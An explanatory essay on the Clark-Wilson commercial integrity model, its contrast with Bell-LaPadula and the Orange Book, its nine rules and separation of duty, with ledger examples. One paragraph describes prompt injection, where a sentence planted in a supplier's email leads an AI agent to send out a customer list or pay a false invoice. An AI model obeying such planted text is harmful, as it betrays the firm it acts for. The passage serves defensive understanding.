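# The Clark-Wilson integrity model and the case against military security models for commercial use

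## What did military security rules protect, and why did businesses object?

The Clark-Wilson model is a set of rules for keeping data in a computer system accurate. David Clark, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and David Wilson, who directed information security services at the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, presented it in April 1987 in a paper called *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. Under their rules, only checked and approved programs can change data that matters to a business, such as a ledger balance, and no one person can carry out every step of a sensitive job. Clark and Wilson also used the paper to challenge the US Department of Defense, whose standard for secure computers then dominated the field. Katzke and Ruthberg (1989) reprinted the paper in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in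 Computer Information Systems*, with reactions from the specialists who met in October 1987 to test it.

The argument depends on the distinction between confidentiality and integrity. Confidentiality means protecting information from disclosure to people not entitled to it. Integrity means protecting data from improper change, so that it stays consistent and accurate. A firm loses confidentiality if a competitor gets hold of its customer list, though every entry may still be correct. If a clerk secretly adds $500 to a friend's account, the firm's data loses integrity even if nobody outside the firm ever sees the account.

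### From classified paper to classified files

American defense agencies had experience securing paper documents before they had to secure computers. In the 1960s they ran their computers in locked vaults, one batch of work at a time, and relied mainly on the vaults for protection. Later machines let many people work at once from terminals. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, gives the example of the Air Force's Military Airlift Command, which ran a mostly unclassified cargo and passenger service but occasionally had to classify a mission that used the same aircraft and crews. By 1970 the command wanted to keep classified information on mainframes that people without a security clearance could also use.

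A Pentagon task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had been studying this kind of problem since 1967. Its members all worked in government or knew the defense agencies intimately, and Ware (1987) recalled in *Computer Security Policy Issues* that none of them represented commercial users. They judged that computer people could never make the classified world reorganize, so they modeled access control inside the computer on the rules for paper documents. Those rules governed who could get hold of a document, but they made no provision for an automated process that works on a user's behalf, which turned out to be the main difference between computers and filing cabinets.

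Checking who may read a document does not stop an authorized reader from making a copy that lacks its protection. Clark and Wilson give the example of someone authorized to hold a Secret document who photocopies it, cuts the classification markings off the copy, and copies it again. The second copy looks unclassified, so the guards at the door let it through. The same thing happens on a computer when a program reads one file and writes its contents into another. The user may do this by mistake or on purpose, or may unknowingly run a Trojan Horse, a program that does its advertised job and a hidden one as well.

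So the system has to control writing as well as reading. Clark and Wilson point out that this has caused much confusion, because strict control over who can write looks like a way to protect integrity, but in the military scheme it exists to stop leaks.

### The two Bell-LaPadula rules

In the early 1970s, David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula gave the policy a mathematical form. In their model, every file and every running program has a security level, and a program's level may not exceed the clearance of the person using it. A program may not read files above its own level or write to files below that level.

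Suppose a system holds a Secret file of convoy sailing dates and an Unclassified file with the week's canteen menu. An analyst with Secret clearance opens a text editor at the Secret level. The editor can read both files but write only to the convoy file. If the editor is a Trojan Horse that tries to copy the sailing dates into the menu, where anyone might find them, the system blocks the write. To correct the menu, the analyst has to start a session at the Unclassified level, where she cannot read the convoy file.

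Let L(x) be the security level of x. For a program p to pass information from file a to file b, it must be able to read a, which requires L(a) ≤ L(p), and write b, which requires L(p) ≤ L(b). Together these give L(a) ≤ L(b). Chaining programs adds more inequalities of the same kind, so as long as the levels stay fixed, information cannot flow to a lower level by this route. This holds whatever the programs contain, so nobody has to inspect them.

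Actual labels carry categories as well as levels. One label ranks at least as high as another only if its level is at least as high and it includes all the other's categories. A file marked Secret for ships and one marked Secret for aircraft therefore cannot be ranked against each other, and information may not flow between them in either direction. Security specialists call a scheme a lattice model if it labels data and users this way and allows information to flow only in permitted directions between labels.

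The two rules do not ensure that data is correct. In the same example, a canteen clerk working at the Unclassified level cannot read the convoy file, but the rules let her program write to it, since writing upward reveals nothing to her. She could replace every sailing date with nonsense. A stricter variant, which permits writing only at one's own level, would stop the clerk but not the analyst, who could still enter any date, true or false.

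The rules were hard to use even when secrecy was the goal. Lipner describes the Military Message Experiment, a Naval Research Laboratory project that showed that a message system built on the Bell-LaPadula model was almost unusable. To work around this, designers let certain "trusted processes" break the rules, but each exception weakened the model's mathematical guarantee.

### Mandatory and discretionary control

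The military rules work only as mandatory controls, which the system enforces and neither the user nor the owner of the data can switch off. Under a discretionary control, the person responsible for a file decides who may read it or write to it, as on an ordinary shared drive. Discretionary control alone cannot enforce the military policy, because that person, or a program acting in their name, may leak the data.

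Military systems generally have both mandatory and discretionary controls. A Secret clearance does not entitle its holder to every Secret file, only to those the job requires. Computer systems apply this "need to know" principle through discretionary controls. The owner of a Secret file can keep it from other people with Secret clearance, but cannot override the labels to share it with someone who lacks that clearance.

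In 1987 William Murray, a colleague of Wilson's at Ernst & Whinney, objected to this vocabulary in a position paper that Katzke and Ruthberg included in their report. He argued that label-based controls are discretionary too, since someone has to classify the data and enroll the users. He preferred to ask when a control becomes fixed and who exercises the judgment. Murray had a fair point about where labels come from, but an analyst in mid-session still can't change them. Donn Parker and Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI International, who summarized the workshop, recorded agreement on a broader usage, in which a control is mandatory if the system enforces it and users cannot alter it, with or without labels. Clark and Wilson needed this broader sense because they considered their own controls mandatory on the grounds that no user could change the list of programs allowed to operate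 on a ledger.

### What the Orange Book graded

In August 1983 the Department of Defense published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book for the color of its cover. It was a scheme for grading commercial products. Ware describes the bargain behind it, in which manufacturers would pay to develop secure software and the government would test and certify it at no charge.

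Grades ran from D, for minimal protection, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. The C classes required discretionary controls and features such as reliable identification of users. B1 added mandatory labels, which the higher B classes required with more rigor. An A1 system offered no more functions than a B3 system, but its makers had designed it so that its security could be formally verified. The evaluators expected manufacturers to move up to higher grades. According to Lipner, who had reviewed the criteria before publication, staff at the evaluation center thought of B1 as "training wheels" for mandatory control and assumed that customers would soon want more rigorous versions.

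Chokhani (1992) summarizes the ladder's focus as protecting information from disclosure and system resources from modification. Protecting system resources covers tampering with the system itself, but not a false entry in the accounts by someone with permission to make entries.

Companies widely used RACF, ACF/2 and CA-TopSecret, add-on packages that controlled access on IBM mainframes, and thought them rather effective. Yet all three received only C ratings when they were evaluated. Clark and Wilson took this as a sign that industry understood its security requirements somewhat differently from how the Orange Book described them.

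According to Lipner's history, RACF finished its evaluation in 1984 in class C1, one step below what the drafters had expected. The reason does not appear in the available documents, but discussion at the time centered on "object reuse," meaning that a new file might contain data left over from a deleted one. IBM's engineers thought that preventing this would slow the system too much. If that was the reason, RACF received a lower rating because of a possible leak, which has little to do with whether it could stop a bookkeeper from committing fraud.

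The ratings are still fairly weak evidence for Clark and Wilson's case. Customer satisfaction doesn't prove that a package prevents fraud, and the C classes did not require mandatory labels. Later demand in the market is more persuasive evidence. According to Lipner, it was evident by 1990 that commercial customers neither required mandatory security controls nor would use them. But government demand for the higher grades was also disappointing, so some of the reluctance must have come from the cost and awkwardness of the systems.

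### The objection from business

Others objected before Clark and Wilson did. Robert Courtney and William Murray both spoke at a government seminar in November 1983, three months after the Orange Book came out, and their talks appear in NIST's *Proceedings of the Sixth Seminar on the DoD Computer Security Initiative* (1983). Theodore Lee of the security company Trusted Information Systems later grouped their objections with those of Clark and Wilson. In a paper that Katzke and Ruthberg reprinted, he wrote that all of them thought the Orange Book's principles did not fit well outside the national security establishment, because the book dealt almost entirely with the release of information, while businesses worried more about unauthorized changes to it. Lee himself thought that some natural extensions of those principles could meet the need.

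Part of the disagreement was about who the likely attacker was. Ware told a business audience in November 1987 that the Orange Book was written with a foreign opponent in mind, one with plenty of money, technical skill and patience. The typical threat to a company was an employee who took advantage of an opportunity and usually had little technical skill. Defense users also had security clearances, so Ware considered them in effect part of the trusted system. A company's staff had not been through comparable vetting, so its computers would need additional safeguards. He also noted that a business can count its losses from theft in dollars and compare them with the price of a safeguard, but that it is very hard to put a figure on the loss of a military secret.

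Clark and Wilson concluded that there is a distinct set of security policies concerned with integrity rather than disclosure, and that these are often the highest priority in commercial data processing. They also concluded that enforcing these policies requires some separate mechanisms, "disjoint from those of the Orange Book." The word "often" allows for businesses whose main worry is secrecy, and "some" allows for the two kinds of policy to share many mechanisms, such as those for identifying users and protecting the controls from tampering.

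Clark and Wilson wanted separate mechanisms because labels don't limit what an authorized user can write to a data item. Under the Orange Book's controls, a bookkeeper with write access to the cash account can enter any number. Clark and Wilson wanted to restrict which programs the bookkeeper could run on the account, so that the bookkeeper could make only the changes those programs allow, and they worked this idea out in nine rules.

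Clark and Wilson offered the Multics operating system as an example. Multics held a B2 rating and enforced military labels, but it used an entirely different mechanism, called protection rings, to ensure that only authorized programs could manipulate a database. This shows that the builders of one respected system used two mechanisms, but not that they needed both. Kenneth Biba in 1977 and Lipner in 1982 had already proposed ways of using labels for integrity. The paper's abstract opposes this approach more firmly than its two conclusions do, stating that a lattice model is "not sufficient to characterize integrity policies."

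Clark and Wilson used "military" and "commercial" as names for two policies rather than two kinds of organization. They called the first policy "military" for convenience, after its origin, but thought it relevant wherever an organization must restrict access to sensitive material. They said that confidentiality is important to businesses and that they were not denying integrity a role in military affairs. Ware pointed out that the armed forces run payrolls, supply depots and medical services, mostly on unclassified data, and that in peacetime the main threat to those systems is fraud and waste by the forces' own people. He suspected that the managers of such systems would find a lot they could use in the Clark-Wilson paper.

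The dispute matters again because of AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by making tool calls, which are requests to run named operations with given arguments, such as "pay invoice" with a supplier and an amount. These operations read or change things outside the model. Prompt injection is text that someone plants in material an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. An agent that handles a company's mail and payments is in much the same position as the analyst's text editor, since it acts with a legitimate user's permissions and an outsider may be able to redirect it. A planted sentence in a supplier's email might cause the agent to send the customer list to a stranger, the kind of flow that military labels are meant to block. It might instead cause the agent to pay a false invoice, which the Bell-LaPadula rules could allow because no secret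 need leave the company.

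## How do the nine Clark-Wilson rules work?

Clark and Wilson took the ideas behind their rules from bookkeeping, which had methods for controlling fraud and error long before computers existed. Bookkeepers wrote in ink and corrected mistakes by adding new entries instead of erasing old ones, so the books contained their own history and an erasure was evidence of fraud. Clark and Wilson apply the same discipline to data by requiring people to change it only through well-formed transactions, which are constrained to preserve its integrity.

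Double-entry bookkeeping constrains changes further. Every transaction has at least two parts, and the parts have to balance. When a firm pays a supplier by check, the bookkeeper reduces both the cash account and accounts payable, the record of what the firm owes. If a clerk writes an unauthorized check and enters only the cash side, the books no longer balance, and anyone who adds them up will notice.

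Suppose a small firm has $50,000 in cash, $12,000 in payables and $38,000 in equity, the owners' share. Cash is its only asset, so its books balance when cash equals payables plus equity. The firm then pays a supplier $4,000.

| | Before | After a proper payment | After a change to cash alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 50,000 | 46,000 | 46,000 |
| Payables | 12,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| Equity | 38,000 | 38,000 | 38,000 |
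| Cash minus payables minus equity | 0 | 0 | −4,000 |

Clark and Wilson call the three balances constrained data items, or CDIs, the data that the integrity policy protects. The amount a clerk types is an unconstrained data item, or UDI, which lies outside the policy and may hold anything. A transformation procedure, or TP, is an approved program that takes the CDIs from one valid state to another. This firm's TP, PaySupplier, makes both halves of a payment. An integrity verification procedure, or IVP, checks whether the CDIs are in a valid state. Here it computes the bottom row of the table, so it accepts the first two columns and rejects the third.

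"Valid" means the data meets every condition the firm's policy sets. Balancing is one such condition, and a real firm would have many others.

### Certification and enforcement

Five of the nine rules, C1 to C5, cover certification, which is a judgment, usually made by a person, that a procedure or permission list is correct. The other four, E1 to E4, cover enforcement, which is what the system then guarantees by itself. The enforcement rules are the same for a bank and a warehouse, while anything specific to the business is handled through the certification rules.

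Many restrictions need both enforcement and certification. Suppose the firm allows payments only during office hours. The system has to provide a clock that nobody can tamper with, which is enforcement, and someone has to certify that PaySupplier reads it properly.

Clark and Wilson wanted to move as much of the work as possible from certification to enforcement, because certification is complex and prone to error, and people have to repeat it after every change to a program. They gave the example of TPs that must run in a certain order. If PaySupplier may run only after a manager's approval, the approval program has to record the approval in a CDI, and PaySupplier has to check for it. The policy is then hidden in the code of two programs, when it would be better as an explicit rule that the system could enforce.

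### C1, C2 and E1: keeping the ledger valid

Rule C1 requires IVPs to ensure that all CDIs are in a valid state when the IVPs run. Without this check, the firm might start with recorded payables of $10,000 when it owed $12,000. Even if the firm then processed every payment correctly, its books would still be wrong by $2,000.

Adding up the columns only tests internal consistency, which means that the records agree with each other. The records also need external consistency, which means that they agree with the world. According to *Commercial Security*, a text from the University of Cambridge's computer laboratory, the Clark-Wilson model rests on the idea that a business's data is a model of some aspect of the business. People can therefore count the stock and the money and compare them with the records. A ledger may balance and still be false, for example if it shows $46,000 when the bank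 holds $45,000 for the firm.

The specialists at the 1987 workshop found the original paper unclear about which kind of consistency an IVP was supposed to check. In comments that Katzke and Ruthberg published with the proceedings, Clark and Wilson replied that a serious cross-check has to cover both kinds. Part of the check therefore has to happen outside the computer. For example, a bank's auditors write to customers and ask them to confirm their balances.

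Rule C2 requires someone to certify that each TP, given valid CDIs, leaves them valid. PaySupplier meets this requirement because a payment of x reduces both cash and payables by x, so the difference between them does not change. Without this rule, the system would run any program that a programmer installed, including one that reduced cash but not payables.

C2 also requires the security officer to record which data each TP may work on, in the form (PaySupplier, (cash, payables)), because certifying a TP for one set of accounts does not certify it for another. If someone runs PaySupplier on cash and equity by mistake, cash falls to $46,000, equity falls to $34,000, payables stay at $12,000, and the books balance. But they now show that the owners withdrew $4,000 and that the firm still owes its supplier.

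Rule E1 requires the system to keep the list of certified combinations and block any other change to a CDI. Without E1, a clerk could open the ledger file in a text editor and type 46,000 over the cash balance, no matter how carefully anyone had certified PaySupplier.

This is hard to guarantee because the ledger program runs on top of an operating system. In their summary of the workshop, Parker and Neumann warned about "superzapping," in which a system programmer or intruder reaches the data through the layers underneath. Someone might also replace the program itself. In a follow-up paper in Ruthberg and Polk's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Data Integrity* (1989), Clark and Wilson pointed out that an altered object module, the machine-readable form of a program, can behave in ways that nobody would expect from reading its source code. They wanted systems to keep the object module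 matched to the source code and to require a second person's involvement before anyone could change the module.

### The induction argument

C1, C2 and E1 together support an argument that the ledger is valid at all times, even between checks. In this argument, V(s) means "state s is valid," and s₀ is the state of the ledger when the IVP last ran.

1. V(s₀) holds, because the IVP confirmed it (C1).
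2. If V(s) holds and T is a certified TP, then V(T(s)) holds (C2).
3. Each later state comes from the one before it through a certified TP, since the system permits no other change (E1).

So s₁ is valid because s₀ was, s₂ is valid because s₁ was, and so on through any number of transactions. Clark and Wilson compared this to mathematical induction. The firm can therefore rely on its books during the working day without stopping to balance them.

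The IVP hardly matters to the proof. Clark and Wilson noted that a firm could start with an empty system, which is valid by definition because it has no data to corrupt, and use only TPs from then on. They kept the IVP for practical reasons. One commentator had observed that they needed it only because they did not trust the rest of their method, and they agreed. Businesses balance their books periodically even when their controls have been good all year. The workshop's group on auditing went further and suggested recording on each CDI the time of its last IVP, because they thought the data became more questionable over time, which would not happen if the induction worked perfectly in practice.

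#### Why the procedures must run one at a time

C2 covers the state before a TP starts and the state after it finishes. Halfway through a payment, PaySupplier may have reduced cash but not yet payables, leaving the ledger briefly invalid. If another TP starts then, its certification offers no assurance about the result, because it was certified only for valid starting states.

Suppose two clerks pay two bills at the same time, one for $4,000 and one for $3,000. Both copies of PaySupplier read the ledger and find cash of $50,000 and payables of $12,000. The first copy writes back $46,000 and $8,000. The second, still using the old figures, then writes back $47,000 and $9,000. The firm has paid out $7,000, but its books show payments of only $3,000. The books still balance, because $47,000 equals $9,000 plus $38,000. Only a comparison with the bank's or the suppliers' records would reveal the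 error.

Clark and Wilson dealt with this in a footnote. They said that the system must ensure that TPs run serially, and that most modern databases could already make concurrent programs produce the same result as if they had run one at a time. But none of the nine rules covers this, and the workshop's group on assurance, led by Earl Boebert of Honeywell, complained that the model left out the crucial topic of synchronization. The group also mentioned atomicity, the requirement that a transaction happen completely or not at all. A power failure between the two halves of a payment would leave the ledger in the state shown in the table's last column, even if nobody had broken a rule.

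IVPs have a similar problem on a system that never stops, because some business transactions are always half finished. Parker and Neumann described a technique in which auditors take a snapshot and set aside the items that do not yet balance. The auditors then take later snapshots and clear each item once its other half has arrived.

#### What the induction depends on

Boebert's group wrote that they "severely question" whether anyone could carry out the induction for a real system, partly because Clark and Wilson relied heavily on balanced books as their example of validity. If balancing were the only condition, users could make any corrupt change to the accounts as long as the books still balanced, as in the example of the payment taken from equity.

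The group also suspected that the argument used "valid" in two senses. Certifiers examining one TP tend to ask whether it keeps the data it touches consistent, but the argument's conclusion is about all the data together. Suppose the firm also keeps an account for each supplier, with $7,000 owed to one and $5,000 to another, and these must add up to total payables. A version of PaySupplier that adjusts cash and total payables but not the supplier's own account would look correct to anyone who examined only the main ledger. After a $4,000 payment, total payables would be $8,000, but the supplier accounts would still add up to $12,000.

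The logic holds despite both objections. If V covers every condition on all the data and each TP preserves V, the conclusion follows. The objections show how much work the second step takes, because someone has to write down every condition that matters and check each TP against all of them. An IVP might not catch a missing condition, because Boebert's group expected programmers to write IVPs as mirror images of the TPs' specifications, so a condition missing from one would probably be missing from the other. The group challenged supporters of the model to specify even a trivial system formally and confirm the induction with the Boyer-Moore theorem prover, an automated proof checker.

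The rules also do not describe how to recover from invalid data. Suppose someone gets around E1 and removes $4,000 from the cash balance alone. PaySupplier changes cash and payables by equal amounts, so the books stay out of balance by $4,000 after every later payment. To repair the ledger, the firm needs a procedure that starts from an invalid state and ends in a valid one, but C2 covers only what a TP does to valid data. The workshop's group on correspondence with reality concluded that systems might need "correcting TPs," the computer's equivalent of the bookkeeper's correcting entry in ink.

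### E2, C3 and E3: tying changes to people

The rules so far would let anyone run PaySupplier. Rule E2 requires the system to keep a second list, in which each entry, called an access triple, names a user, a TP and the CDIs that the TP may access on that user's behalf. If Ann pays the bills, her triple would be (Ann, PaySupplier, (cash, payables)). The system refuses any execution that does not match a triple on the list.

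The triple allows Ann to start a program, which determines what changes she can make to the ledger file. She has no direct access to the file, whereas an ordinary write permission would let her put anything in it.

Triples can enforce limits that two separate lists cannot, if one list shows which programs each user may run and the other shows which data each program may change. Suppose the firm opens a branch with its own cash and payables. Ann pays head office's bills and Ben pays the branch's, and both use PaySupplier. The first list would have to allow both of them to run the program, and the second would have to allow the program to change both sets of accounts. Ann could then pay head office's bills with the branch's money. Triples would stop her, because they link Ann, PaySupplier and the head office accounts in a single entry.

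In their follow-up paper, Clark and Wilson called the triple their model's most distinctive feature. They thought an administrator might approximate its effect with ordinary access lists by treating a program both as something users may run and as something that may act on data, but they considered the result "neither obvious nor precise."

E2 also makes E1 formally redundant. If the system allows only executions that match a triple, and each triple contains a certified combination of TP and data, then every change to a CDI already comes from a certified TP. Removing the user's name from each triple gives the list that E1 requires. Clark and Wilson acknowledged this but kept both rules because they thought E1 concerned internal consistency and E2 external consistency, and that it helped to keep the two problems separate. They also kept both because two lists can be shorter than one if the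 entries use wild cards. An administrator might give Ann "all payment programs, all head office accounts" in a single line and use the E1 list to exclude the combinations that nobody has certified.

Boebert's group was less happy with the use of individual names. Other discussions at the workshop had suggested that a person's role in the organization should determine which programs they can run, and the auditing group wanted to replace "user" with "job function" in many places. If the list names Ann, for example, someone has to find and change all her triples when she moves to the sales department.

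Rule C3 requires someone to certify that the triples, taken together, achieve separation of duty, meaning that no one can complete a sensitive task alone. Each of Ann's triples might look reasonable by itself, but if together they let her add a supplier, record a delivery and make a payment, she could invent a company and pay it while the books still balanced.

Rule E3 requires the system to authenticate, or verify the identity of, everyone who tries to run a TP. Otherwise, Ben could type Ann's name and use her triples. Military systems need the same rule, but they use the verified identity to look up a clearance, while a commercial system is more likely to use it to divide responsibility among people.

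The workshop's group on identity verification observed that Clark and Wilson had required authentication without modeling it. The group added that each user name should belong to one person and should not be reused while the firm keeps its audit records. Otherwise an investigator who finds "jsmith" in a five-year-old entry would not know which J. Smith it meant. In their follow-up paper, Clark and Wilson argued that passwords were not good enough for systems with high expectations of integrity, because a user can give one away without anyone else's cooperation. They preferred a device that computes a response to a challenge from the system, because lending someone the device is less trivial than telling them a password.

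Authentication also complicates the induction argument. The list of users is a CDI, and the program that maintains it relies on authentication, which relies on the list. Boebert's group thought that circular dependencies like this invalidated Clark and Wilson's method of proof. That seems too strong, because an administrator could set up the first entries by hand and check them, and the induction could then cover the user list and the ledger as a single state. But the certifiers would have to examine the login system and the accounting programs together, which is a much larger job than checking PaySupplier.

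### C4: the audit log

Rule C4 requires someone to certify that every TP logs enough information for an investigator to reconstruct what it did. Suppose Ann runs PaySupplier and the ledger ends up at $46,000, $8,000 and $38,000. These figures would be the same whether the money went to the firm's paper supplier or to Ann's brother. A log entry might record that on March 3 Ann used PaySupplier to send $4,000 to a particular supplier against a particular invoice. Without such a record, a dishonest employee could commit a fraud within the rules and nobody could trace it afterward.

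Clark and Wilson treated the log as another CDI. The TP that writes to it can only add entries at the end, so earlier entries stay in place, as they did when ledgers were written in ink. E1 already prevents anyone from editing a CDI by other means, so the log needed no special enforcement rule. It did need a certification rule, because the operating system can detect that Ann ran PaySupplier but may not be able to determine which invoice she was paying or why that matters. The workshop's group on granularity noted that some events are visible only to the TP.

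That group agreed with the principle but disliked the wording. It doubted that an append-only file was the only way to keep a log safe, and it recommended keeping several independent logs instead of relying heavily on the one the TPs write. The recommendation makes sense because under C4 the same program makes the change and logs it, so a fault in PaySupplier could produce both a bad payment and a misleading entry. The group also wanted each TP to record whether it ended normally, at the user's request, because it could not leave the CDIs valid, or because something outside had stopped it.

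Workshop participants also disagreed about what the log was for. Boebert's group could not tell whether Clark and Wilson meant it to hold people accountable, restore lost data, or both. Parker and Neumann reported the clarification that "reconstructed" referred to the audit trail, which investigators would use to determine whether a loss had occurred, and not to rebuilding the application after a failure. The auditing group thought this too narrow and wanted the log to support recovery, monitoring and billing as well. These uses need different data. For example, a record sufficient to restore a balance may not help identify who authorized the payment.

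### C5: data from outside

New information generally enters the system as a UDI, such as an amount typed by a clerk or an invoice sent by a supplier. Rule C5 covers any TP that takes a UDI as input. Someone must certify that, for every possible value of the UDI, the TP makes either a valid change or no change. The TP turns the UDI into a CDI or rejects it.

"Every possible value" is a demanding standard. Suppose a clerk means to type 2,000 but types 20,000. If PaySupplier accepts the figure, cash falls to $30,000 and payables fall to −$8,000. The books still balance, but the firm has paid out more than it owed all its suppliers combined. If the clerk types −4,000, cash rises to $54,000 and payables to $16,000. The books balance again, although the firm has received no money and taken on no debt. PaySupplier must reject both entries, along with letters in place of digits and any other invalid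 input, whether accidental or deliberate.

Boebert's group thought that C2 already covered this. Logically, they were probably right, since a TP that makes valid books invalid when it receives a strange input does not preserve validity. C5 is still useful as a separate rule because a certifier who tests PaySupplier on a hundred ordinary invoices may think that C2 is satisfied. Clark and Wilson also departed from Biba by including the conversion of unconstrained data into constrained data in the model, where Biba had left it to a security officer or a trusted process.

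In another of his position papers for the workshop, Murray described how such checks work. If a clerk enters a customer number with eight letters where the system expects seven digits, the system can reject it immediately. If the number has the right form, the system can look it up and display the customer's name and address, so that the clerk notices if it belongs to somebody else. Murray cited a National Bureau of Standards estimate that correcting a mistyped character costs a dime on the spot and perhaps two dollars once the error has reached the database. The cost rises sharply if the firm has manufactured or shipped goods because of the error.

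These checks can establish that an input is acceptable, but not that it is true. An invoice for $4,000 may have a real supplier's number, a sensible amount and a correct date even though the goods never arrived. PaySupplier cannot detect this, so the model relies on different people recording the order, the delivery and the payment, and on an occasional IVP in which someone counts the goods in the storeroom.

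### E4: who may change the lists

The other rules all depend on lists of which TPs may change which data and which users may run which TPs. Under rule E4, only someone with the authority to certify a TP or other entity may change the lists associated with it, and nobody who can certify an entity may have the right to execute it.

Suppose the first part of E4 were missing, and Ann's manager, who is in charge of the ledger, could edit the lists. He could write a program that reduced cash alone, add it to the list for the ledger and give himself a triple to run it. E1 and E2 would not stop him, because the program and the triple would both be on the lists. In effect, he would have discretionary control of the ledger. Under E4, being in charge of the ledger does not by itself let him decide which programs may change it. Clark and Wilson said that this rule makes their scheme mandatory, because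 only the people who certify what goes on the lists can change them.

The auditing group suggested treating new programs like new data. A newly written TP would start as a UDI, which is untrusted, and a special procedure would either promote it to regular use or reject it. The group also proposed dropping E4 as a separate rule, arguing that the lists are themselves data and that E2 could control changes to them like any other operation. This would shorten the model, but E2 alone would allow a triple that let Ann edit her own permissions. E4 rules out that triple in advance, so administrators don't have to know to avoid creating it.

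The second part of the rule bars certifiers from running the programs they certify. Otherwise, a security officer could certify a program that paid his own company and then run it. E4 means he needs someone else to run it. Clark and Wilson admitted that their system was still worse at preventing misuse by security officers than by ordinary users, because deciding what counts as a proper division of duties requires so much discretion. In the follow-up paper, they proposed dividing the officer's job as well, so that a person who adds new users cannot also change what those users are allowed to do.

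## What does separation of duty prevent?

The procedures that keep a ledger balanced cannot establish whether its entries are true. Suppose Ann, who pays the small firm's bills, can also place orders and record deliveries. She sets up a company called Northside Paper, orders $4,000 worth of paper from it, and records that the paper has arrived. This adds $4,000 to inventory, the value of the goods the firm holds, and $4,000 to payables. Ann then pays Northside's bill from the firm's cash. With inventory as a second asset, the firm's books balance when cash plus inventory equals payables plus equity.

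| | Before | After the false delivery | After the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 50,000 | 50,000 | 46,000 |
| Inventory | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Payables | 12,000 | 16,000 | 12,000 |
| Equity | 38,000 | 38,000 | 38,000 |
| Cash plus inventory minus payables minus equity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goods actually in the storeroom | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the purchase were real, only the last row would differ, which is not part of the ledger. Every procedure Ann ran did what its certifiers had approved. The books are internally consistent but no longer externally consistent, because they list paper that does not exist. The owners' share is really worth $34,000.

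Someone could discover the fraud by counting the paper. In comments that Katzke and Ruthberg published, Clark and Wilson described this kind of check as a form of separation of duty, because a thief would have to defeat both the everyday procedures and the count. They admitted that the count might come too late to recover the money, but thought it would still deter people. A count also requires something outside the computer to compare with the data, and for some data, such as a weather forecast, nothing is available until the forecast day arrives.

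### Splitting a purchase among four people

To stop the fraud earlier, the firm can divide the purchase among several people, as rule C3 requires for sensitive tasks. Carla places orders, Dev receives deliveries, Ella approves invoices after comparing them with the orders and deliveries, and Ann pays the approved invoices.

If Ann now invents a bill from Northside, Ella will find no matching order or delivery. If Carla orders paper from Northside, none will arrive for Dev to sign for. If Dev records a delivery that never happened, Ella will find that nobody ordered it. If Ella approves a false invoice, Ann can see that the order and delivery records are missing. The same arrangement catches honest mistakes, such as a supplier billing for 100 boxes after delivering 80.

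Dev could still sign for a real delivery of paper and take some of it home. The records would match, and only a count of the storeroom would reveal the shortage, so someone else has to count the stock. Parker and Neumann's summary of the 1987 workshop gives the accountants' version of this rule, in which one worker has access to the assets, another keeps the records, and a third authorizes transactions.

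The workshop group that Wilson led on correspondence with reality set a general standard that no one should be able to cause substantial damage, by mistake or on purpose, without colluding with someone else. The group also wanted at least two people, working independently, to take part in any check of the records against the world. It gave the example of a bank teller who counts out cash and hands it to a customer, who counts it again.

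The city of Dixon, Illinois, had no separation of duty to protect it from its comptroller, Rita Crundwell, who stole about $53.7 million between 1990 and 2012. She opened a bank account in the city's name, moved public money into it and spent the money on herself. To explain the transfers to the city's auditors, she made up invoices that appeared to come from the State of Illinois. She controlled both the accounts and the paperwork, so no colleague had to confirm that the city owed the state anything. Annual audits missed the theft for two decades. It came to light when a colleague filling in for Crundwell asked the bank for the city's statements and found an account she did not recognize.

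### How likely is collusion to succeed?

Separation of duty offers less protection against people who collude. If Carla orders paper from Northside and Dev signs for it, Ella and Ann will see a proper order and delivery record. In their original paper, Clark and Wilson therefore suggested choosing at random who performs each step, so that conspirators could succeed only by chance.

Suppose a larger firm has 20 clerks, and two of them, Carla and Dev, must control both ordering and receiving to cheat on a purchase. If the firm always assigns them those steps, they can cheat on every purchase. If the system picks two different clerks at random each time, there are 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 possible pairs, so Carla and Dev get both steps once in 190 purchases on average. With four conspirators, six of the 190 pairs could cheat, or about one in 32.

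The protection is weaker if the conspirators can wait for a favorable assignment. Over 190 purchases, Carla and Dev have about a 63 percent chance of being assigned both steps of the same purchase at least once. If they can see the assignments in advance, they need only behave honestly until then. The fraud is much riskier if the system chooses the receiver after Carla has placed the order. Dev then has a one in 19 chance of getting the job, and otherwise an honest clerk will be waiting for paper that never comes. Parker and Neumann therefore recommended assigning duties so that workers would not know who else was handling a transaction.

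A drawback of random assignment is that all 20 clerks need permission to perform both steps, so the system has to prevent any clerk from performing both on the same purchase.

### Weak and strong separation

Participants in the 1987 workshop agreed that some ways of dividing work are better than others. Parker and Neumann suggested this order, from weakest to strongest:

1. Reviewing samples of people's work.
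2. Dual control, such as having two people enter the same data.
3. Giving each step in a sequence to a different worker.
4. Frequently rotating those workers.
5. Using different but equivalent checks on the data.
6. Assigning the steps dynamically.
7. Rotating workers at random.

Dual control ranks low because both people may rely on the same bad evidence. If two typists copy $4,000 from Northside's invoice, their entries will agree. Comparing the entries catches typing errors but doesn't reveal that the invoice is false. Wilson's group thought separation was much stronger when people used independent processes to reach the same result. If Ella reads the invoice while Dev counts boxes, a false invoice won't affect Dev's count.

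Separation of duty also works better when the people involved have conflicting motives. A storekeeper who has to answer for missing stock has reason not to sign for paper that never arrived. Clark and Wilson thought such conflicts made collusion less likely. They did not expect a computer to work out people's motives, so someone still has to judge whether a division of duties is good enough.

The ranking was a judgment by experienced people, and no experiment supported it. Wilson's group discussed weak and strong forms but reached no real conclusion. Workshop participants recommended research on how to measure the strength of a separation. According to Ruthberg and Polk, the follow-up workshop in January 1989 still listed separation of duties among the main areas that needed research.

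### People, accounts and the partition model

In their comments after the 1987 workshop, Clark and Wilson pointed out that people commit fraud, so separation rules have to apply to people. But a computer applies them to user accounts. If Carla has a second account under another name, she can place an order with one and record the delivery with the other, and the system will treat her as two users.

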